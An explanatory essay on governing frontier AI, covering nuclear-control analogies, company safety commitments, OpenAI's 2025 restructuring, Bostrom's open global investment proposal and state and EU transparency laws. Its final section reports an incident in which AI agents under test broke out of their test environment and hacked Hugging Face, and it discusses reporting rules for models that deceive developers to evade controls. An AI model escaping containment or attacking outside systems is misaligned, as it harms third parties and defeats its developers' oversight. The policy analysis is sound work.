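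The bookkeeping no longer works once training ends. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief can copy it without leaving anything missing for inspectors to find. The weights of Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its release in early 2023. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a stolen copy could operate at a site too small for inspectors to notice.

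Thresholds also become less useful over time. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. A size threshold set to capture GPT-3 would have missed these smaller models.

Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for. A kilogram of plutonium is equally dangerous wherever it is, but two models trained with the same amount of computing power can have very different abilities. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that people can easily understand why a nuclear weapon might be dangerous, while accident risks from AI are subtler and depend more on theory. AI inspectors could establish that a company had trained a very large model and still face a dispute about whether the model was dangerous.

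AI also differs from nuclear technology in that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades. A country that signs a treaty can still pass a law requiring its companies to admit inspectors. The companies would worry about their trade secrets, but the IAEA's statute offers a partial precedent for protecting them, since it forbids the agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work.

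Governments may also be harder to persuade to limit AI than nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough protected bombs to retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security, which makes a limit easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If governments agreed to an IAEA for AI, it could monitor the training of the largest models fairly well, but it would have little control over copies. Its most important work would so come before and during training, and much would depend on how well companies guarded their weights.

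### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Ten years before countries agreed on the IAEA's statute, the United States proposed a much stronger body. Government advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. Their Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs, run every dangerous plant and do its own research. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed.

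Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it friendlier to business. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only license or inspect. The same choice arises with AI, where a public body could take over the most dangerous work or supervise the companies that do it. Baruch also wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

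The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed Baruch's order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and work out enforcement afterwards, and the Soviet veto would remain. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals were still not adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

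One obstacle was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place. The United States could have learned what resources the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan. Another obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to attack.

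Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to overcome this. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and were surprised when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

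Any agreement to slow AI faces two obstacles. The leader must give up some of its advantage before it can be sure that others are complying, and every party must admit inspectors who might learn valuable secrets. The second problem is easier if inspectors count chips, because they learn less that way than by reading a company's code. People who later drafted treaties to ban superintelligence had to work out how much such limited checks could verify.

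The analogy is imperfect. In 1946 the world had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, and no AI disaster has had a comparable effect on public opinion. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946. Bremmer and Suleyman were more pessimistic in 2023, writing that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss.

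### A panel, a laboratory or a certifier

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a different kind of international body, a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The AI panel would regularly evaluate the state of the technology, forecast its effects and consider technical policy options. It would have no power over private firms, and without access to their unreleased models it would learn about new dangers late. It would be useful mainly because it would give rival governments a shared account of the risks as a basis for negotiation. The UN later created its own scientific panel on AI.

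A joint laboratory would go much further. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund and govern together. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and OpenAI's idea of a government project that "many current efforts become part of" is similar. Companies that joined would hand their most dangerous research to a body without shareholders. But a company that stayed out could still race to develop superintelligence, so the laboratory would need a ban on outside projects, with inspectors to enforce it. The laboratory would also concentrate a great deal of power in one place, and governments would have to agree on who controlled what it built.

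In 2023 a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed an international body for civilian AI that would leave companies in private hands. It would be similar to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, while national regulators deal with the airlines themselves. The AI body would certify countries whose regulators met international standards, and certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. A company would answer to its own national regulator, and it would lose foreign customers if that regulator was too lax.

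The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* cites aviation as a case where companies competed to be safer, and notes that early proposals to put aircraft under world control failed. Regulators can learn from crashes, and no single crash threatens the whole world. Certification could suit ordinary AI products for the same reason, but it is less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

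Bremmer and Suleyman also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. It would respond to AI emergencies, order the removal of extremely dangerous models from the internet and deal directly with the largest companies. They wanted it to stop companies escaping rules by changing where they were based, the same problem that made a Delaware judge doubt that corporate law could remedy external harm.

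### Should companies sign agreements?

Bremmer and Suleyman thought all of these bodies would fail without the companies. They argued that because a handful of firms decided what AI models could do and who could use them, the companies should attend international summits and sign agreements alongside governments. They also expected companies that helped write the rules to be more cooperative, and regulators to have less need for harsh measures later.

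Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged that giving companies a seat would make the arrangement less legitimate. Executives who sign an agreement gain a say over rules for everyone, though voters can neither choose nor remove them. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore wanted governments to keep the final veto and to guard against regulatory capture. Suleyman had an interest in the proposal because his company, Inflection, would get a seat.

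Their case is strongest on expertise. Governments cannot write sensible tests for systems they know nothing about, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies. But a government does not necessarily need a company's consent to get its knowledge. It can require the company by law to hand over evidence, as it does with drug manufacturers. Consent matters more when governments are unwilling or too slow to legislate, as was largely the case in 2023. Companies signed agreements with governments in 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since studied how well the companies kept them.

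### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outsiders
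- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish the capabilities, limits and safety tests of their models
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The commitments did not specify any test result that should stop a release. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, which were to last until laws covering the same issues came into force.

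A year later, the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* reported some welcome progress "with big caveats". Companies were testing their models more and working on watermarks for AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, was a fuller audit. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

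The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to meet the standard for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

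Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. An inspector counting chips would miss the theft of weights, so this weakness matters more than a low score for public education.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require publication. It is also sensible to keep some security measures secret. Several companies that scored zero on securing model weights hardly developed models of their own, so that promise did not fit them well.

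Other scores were probably too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the questions on identifying AI-generated content, which helped raise the average for those questions to 92%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that undermined it. They could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did. They recommended more precise promises and a public report from each company six months after signing.

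### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The declaration placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers but created no regulator. Participants also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report was an early step towards an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

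A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute to do this, but it depended on the companies for access. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the institute early access to their next models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to identify the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model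 at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Unlike the White House commitments, this gave outsiders a stated limit they could judge a release against. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the nonprofit evaluator METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it when a rival is about to release a better model. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that the United States had no binding rules to make companies keep the promise. Each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them, and could rewrite any threshold that became inconvenient.

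## 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's restructuring and the case for wide share ownership

In December 2024, seven months after signing the Seoul commitments, OpenAI announced a plan to change who controlled it. Its capped-profit business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would run itself. The nonprofit would get some shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had expected and that investors providing that much wanted conventional equity.

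The plan would have left the nonprofit rich but no longer in control of OpenAI. Critics objected that the public would lose the one body with a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission first. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which its board rejected. In April the open letter *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to keep the nonprofit in control.

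Those two officials could challenge the plan in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, when news of the conversion came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI backed down and said the nonprofit would control the new PBC.

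Jennings's department attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in taking credit, and the letter and lawsuits may also have mattered. Still, the review lasted more than a year, in a state that Aprill and colleagues had called hands-off with nonprofits.

### The October 2025 settlement

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

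The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received every dollar above the caps. It now gets about 26 cents of each extra dollar, plus additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

These percentages do not determine who runs the company, because the nonprofit also holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Bonta put this and other conditions into a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main safety provisions are:

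- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns or any other interest.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety.
- The committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings and gets the same information as its directors.

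The first condition goes well beyond ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion company could gain $50 billion by releasing a model early, at a 1% chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage. OpenAI's directors could not count the $50 billion in favour of release. They could still argue that getting a useful model to people sooner serves the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. They would also have to recognise the decision as a safety issue for the condition to apply.

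The committee's power to halt a release is stronger than anything Anthropic gave its trustees. It is less clear how freely the committee would use that power, since the same people can sit on both boards and would then be supervising themselves. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not also be directors of the PBC.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The closest it came was firing Altman in 2023, but employees and suppliers forced it to take him back within days. The settlement strengthened the nonprofit's legal powers but did nothing to reduce the influence of those groups.

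The nonprofit could also give away its control, because its power to appoint directors lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them. Delaware and California also differ on OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Under Delaware's conditions, the PBC is to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, while California's agreement requires the PBC only to publish the charter.

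### What an attorney general can enforce

Because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, Delaware's attorney general legally represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state. Either attorney general can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect its purpose. A citizen who suspects such neglect can only complain to one of these officials, and a shareholder in the PBC has no say in who sits on the nonprofit's board.

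Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission, a sale of control or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement, and neither side can end it without the other's consent.

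The attorney general gets three weeks' notice of a change but cannot veto it. If he disliked the change, he could use that time to persuade OpenAI or prepare a lawsuit. The agreement does not require OpenAI to notify him before it releases a model.

Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is for anyone else to enforce a charity's mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In May 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026).

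In August 2026, Bonta opened a formal investigation into a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A private person such as Musk can demand evidence only after filing a lawsuit.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) sets out his allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also called the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at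 large. A state can bring such claims against any company, so similar suits could reach developers with no nonprofit parent, but this one came after the incident.

The attorneys general are also unusual representatives for humanity. They are elected by voters in Delaware and California, which together have about half a percent of the world's population. The settlement also reflects state interests. The first condition in California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on safety. An official who wants to keep a large employer in the state has a reason to go easy on it, although Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

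In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential preliminary paperwork for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The filing did not commit the company to listing. A listing would let many more people own part of OpenAI and lower the stake needed to sue over how the PBC balances interests to $2 million. But as long as the nonprofit keeps its Class N rights, the new shareholders would not appoint the directors.

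### Bostrom's open global investment model

OpenAI's settlement is meant to protect the public by keeping shareholders out of the most dangerous decisions. A proposal published three months earlier would do nearly the opposite, by letting people and governments around the world become shareholders. It came from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. His paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI under five conditions.

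1. **Wide international shareholding.** Anyone may buy shares, including the governments and citizens of rival countries, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
2. **Protection from expropriation.** The host government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell. The company makes seizure harder by putting some of its data centres abroad.
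3. **Stronger corporate governance.** The board meets more often than at an ordinary large company and has its own resources for oversight. The company may be a PBC.
4. **A government framework for responsible AI.** The host government sets safety standards, and it can block a product or even halt the development of more advanced models until the company meets them.
5. **International agreements.** Countries add whatever further rules they want and can agree on.

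Bostrom describes this model as basically the status quo, with improvements. He offers it for comparison with other models, without much conviction that it is the best. He means it for the period before full superintelligence, and expects governance to need more fundamental changes after that.

He also leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could help it gain a large lead by subsidising it, restricting rivals' access to chips and letting it buy competitors. That lead would give the company time to stop and work on safety. If there were several, none would have as much power, but each would have less freedom to slow down.

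The most unusual protection against expropriation is a shared off switch. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's data centres, which keep running only while they receive at least four messages. If the United States seized the company, any six of the nine countries, but no fewer, could shut down the data centres by withholding their messages.

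### A state project, a joint laboratory or a satellite consortium

Bostrom compares his model with three others. One is a state project like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Another is a joint laboratory modelled on CERN. The third would copy Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Its member countries owned shares and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system.

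| | Who is included | Incentives | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open global investment** | Anyone who can afford shares | Companies keep their business, and rivals can share the profits | Uses existing companies and law |
| **Manhattan-style project** | One country | Companies lose out, and rivals have more reason to race | Needs massive public funding |
| **CERN-like laboratory** | Member countries | Rival powers may accept it, but AI companies may resist | Slow to set up, with secrets hard to protect |
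| **Intelsat-like consortium** | Member governments | Members earn a return, but private investors have no stake to defend | Needs a treaty and public money |

He assesses inclusiveness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96, since Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership of a company with typical shareholders would be slightly less unequal than ownership of the national project.

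That comparison is fair for profits, as long as AI companies have typical shareholders. If founders, employees and early backers owned most of a company, its ownership would be far more unequal than that of the stock market as a whole. The coefficient is also a poor measure of control. In a democracy, poor citizens have as many votes as rich ones, and they can vote out the government that runs the project. Bostrom doubts that a secret state project would stay under democratic control. Few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

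His argument on feasibility is stronger. No international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and creating one could take years, whereas investors can buy shares under existing laws. He also thinks American property law is more dependable than American promises to other countries. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war to keep cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this.

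But a government that pays compensation can still take the company. The constitutional rule protects the value of an investor's shares but not the votes attached to them, so foreign owners could be compensated and still lose all influence over how the United States used the technology. The off switch would protect their influence better, if the United States ever agreed to it.

Bostrom concedes that countries might regard a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than an American company, and that such a collaboration might make it easier for them to avoid American taxes on their share of the profits. None of the four models would stop outsiders from starting a competing project, as the Soviet Union and its allies did when they built a satellite network to rival Intelsat.

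### Would shareholders vote for caution?

Wide ownership could also change what shareholders want. Suppose an investor owns one-thousandth of the company in the earlier example and would bear one-thousandth of the harm from a disaster. Early release would earn her $50 million. But the 1% chance of $20 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $200 billion, and her share is $200 million. She would lose $150 million on average, so she would vote against it. If people like her held most of the votes, the company's interests would match the public's much more closely.

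Such investors would also have less reason to want a race. In the earlier two-company example, a company that races alone gains $40 billion and costs its rival $60 billion. Someone who owns a thousandth of each company would gain $40 million and lose $60 million, so she would prefer that neither company raced.

Bostrom's case rests more on property rights and on giving rivals a stake, but he also argues that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so much that their interests beyond profit would influence the company more than usual.

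The argument depends on investors bearing enough of the harm. In this example, an investor favours early release if her share of the harm is less than a quarter of her share of the company. A founder who owns 10% of the company and little else would gain $5 billion from early release, while the 1% chance of losing his $100 billion stake would cost him an expected $1 billion. He would lose money on average only if the disaster cost him more than another $400 billion, which he does not have. He therefore has no financial reason to vote for caution, though he might still do so because he could die in the disaster.

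Even a fully diversified investor may bear too little of the damage to vote against early release. Much of the damage would consist of deaths, illness and lost wages, not all of which would reduce the value of investments. If only a fifth of the $20 trillion fell on assets that investors own, someone with a thousandth of all those assets would face an expected loss of $40 million. That is less than her $50 million gain, so she would vote for early release.

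People who own no shares have no vote, although the disaster could kill them too. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so the people with the most votes would also be best able to protect themselves from smaller disasters. Bostrom replies that poor people would have even less influence over an American state project or a privately held company. He adds that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on poor people's behalf. This would help only if those institutions voted as their members wished. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies.

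Unequal voting rights could remove what influence is left. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If everyone else held one-vote shares, a founder who owned a thousandth of the company would have slightly more than half the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only examples and that votes, like shares, should ideally be widely distributed. But founders have good reason to insist on high-vote shares, and he defends the model partly on the grounds that people like them would accept it.

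Finally, shareholders do not vote on releases. To influence them, shareholders would have to elect directors who shared their view, and under *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, those directors would still owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. The business judgment rule would probably protect a cautious board anyway. At OpenAI, shareholders could not elect such a board, however many of them there were.

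### Objections and replies

Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the paper with Bostrom in August 2025. One objected that a company's fiduciary duty to its shareholders would outweigh any vague duty to humanity, and that competition would push it to put speed before safety. Another argued that the profit motive corrupts people inside companies, as it had in the tobacco industry. Bostrom answered that government officials and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics would need to show that companies are worse.

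He also pointed out that under his model the company can decide not to build or release a dangerous system and the host government can forbid it, whereas in a state project the government alone decides. Having two vetoes is a real advantage if the company and the government are independent. However, the model encourages politicians and other powerful people to buy shares so that they will defend the company against expropriation, and the same shares would give them a reason to oppose a costly safety rule. The paper also leaves the details of regulation outside its scope, so the government's veto, on which public safety mostly depends, is the least developed part of the proposal.

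The reader who raised fiduciary duty also worried that a company that became the most powerful in history could block later reforms, making a temporary arrangement permanent. In his paper, Bostrom offers only the hope that decision-makers will understand the situation better by then, perhaps with advice from superintelligent AI. Elsewhere in the discussion, he suggested that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rates did not become confiscatory. Such taxes would redistribute money but not shareholders' votes. Data centres abroad and foreign off switches would also make it harder for a later government to take control, even for good reasons.

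One reader objected on grounds of legitimacy. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to add to the danger. He found it hard to accept a model that would give founders and early investors an enormous windfall for increasing the risk to everyone else. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against taking away their gains afterwards.

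Another reader said that nobody had asked the public whether it accepted the risk, and that he would refuse the gamble even at 99 to 1 odds of a good outcome. Bostrom thought that people alive today could expect to live much longer if AGI were developed, even if the chance of making it safe were quite small. His argument is about what would be good for people, so it does not answer the complaint that they never agreed to the risk. Bostrom accepted that anyone who wanted to stop AGI altogether would presumably need a different model, and said he thought developers were more likely to make AI safe than governments were to shut it down.

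## 2025 and 2026: transparency laws and what they reveal

Shareholders, trustees and attorneys general can use their powers well only if they know what a company is doing. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that make frontier AI companies disclose how they handle severe risks, and similar duties took effect in the European Union (EU).

Disclosure changes a company's conduct only if four things happen in order. Someone at the company records a fact, such as a failed safety test. The company publishes it or reports it to an official. Someone outside the company understands what it means. Then someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, a judge or a large customer, acts on it. If each step had an independent 70% chance of happening, all four would happen only 24% of the time. A company may also behave better in advance because it expects outsiders to find out, but that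 expectation depends on the same steps.

### California's SB 53

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, as Mission Local recounts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and state bodies check what the companies claim.

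The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

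When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any involvement by outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 gives legal force to part of what companies promised in Seoul. A company that ignored its framework used to risk only embarrassment, but in California it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies still set their own thresholds, though, and the law does not let the state block a release. The maximum penalty is also tiny for companies this large, at 0.002% of the $50 billion that releasing a model early was worth in the earlier example.

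Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Without those audits, outsiders mostly read what a company's staff have written about its own tests.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's risk level, but it could not sue, since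 only the attorney general can do so under the law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences. One is that the act gives New York's financial services department broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can adapt some requirements as models change, without new legislation.

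The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

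| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Strictest duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Similar tests of computing power and revenue | Models above 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue |
| **Public information** | Safety framework and a report on each released model | Much the same as California | Summary of training data, plus summaries of safety documents where needed |
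| **For regulators only** | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and risks from internal use | Technical documents, full safety framework and model reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblowers** | New protection for staff who manage severe risks | No new protection | General EU whistleblower law, from August 2026 |
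| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Much of the information the EU requires from companies goes only to the European Commission's AI Office, so journalists and researchers may learn more from a Californian report. But under EU law, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a $600 million fine, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model, or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, which neither American law allows a regulator to do.

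### A hack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether state law required OpenAI to report the incident. The California and New York laws, and a similar one passed in Illinois, define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt.

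That left the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the incident met each condition. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but public accounts at the time did not establish whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet because the damage was small. A company would need to investigate an incident to settle such questions, but reports are meant to prompt that investigation.

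At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Some limit is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one, but a model breaking out of its developer's test and attacking another company is not a trivial incident. The EU's Code is broader because it also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is injured, within five days.

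The public found out anyway because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI revealed its own part five days later. Officials then used powers unrelated to AI transparency laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Bonta, who was investigating OpenAI for California, said he was watching whether the industry complied with state laws on matters such as consumer protection and data security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the agents had broken out without attacking anyone, outsiders would have depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them.

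Even a mandatory report would have contained little. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask follow-up questions, such as how the company detected the breach and how long that took. They would also require brief reports of any surprising event that reveals advanced capabilities or a security failure, with a longer deadline if the event needs no emergency response.

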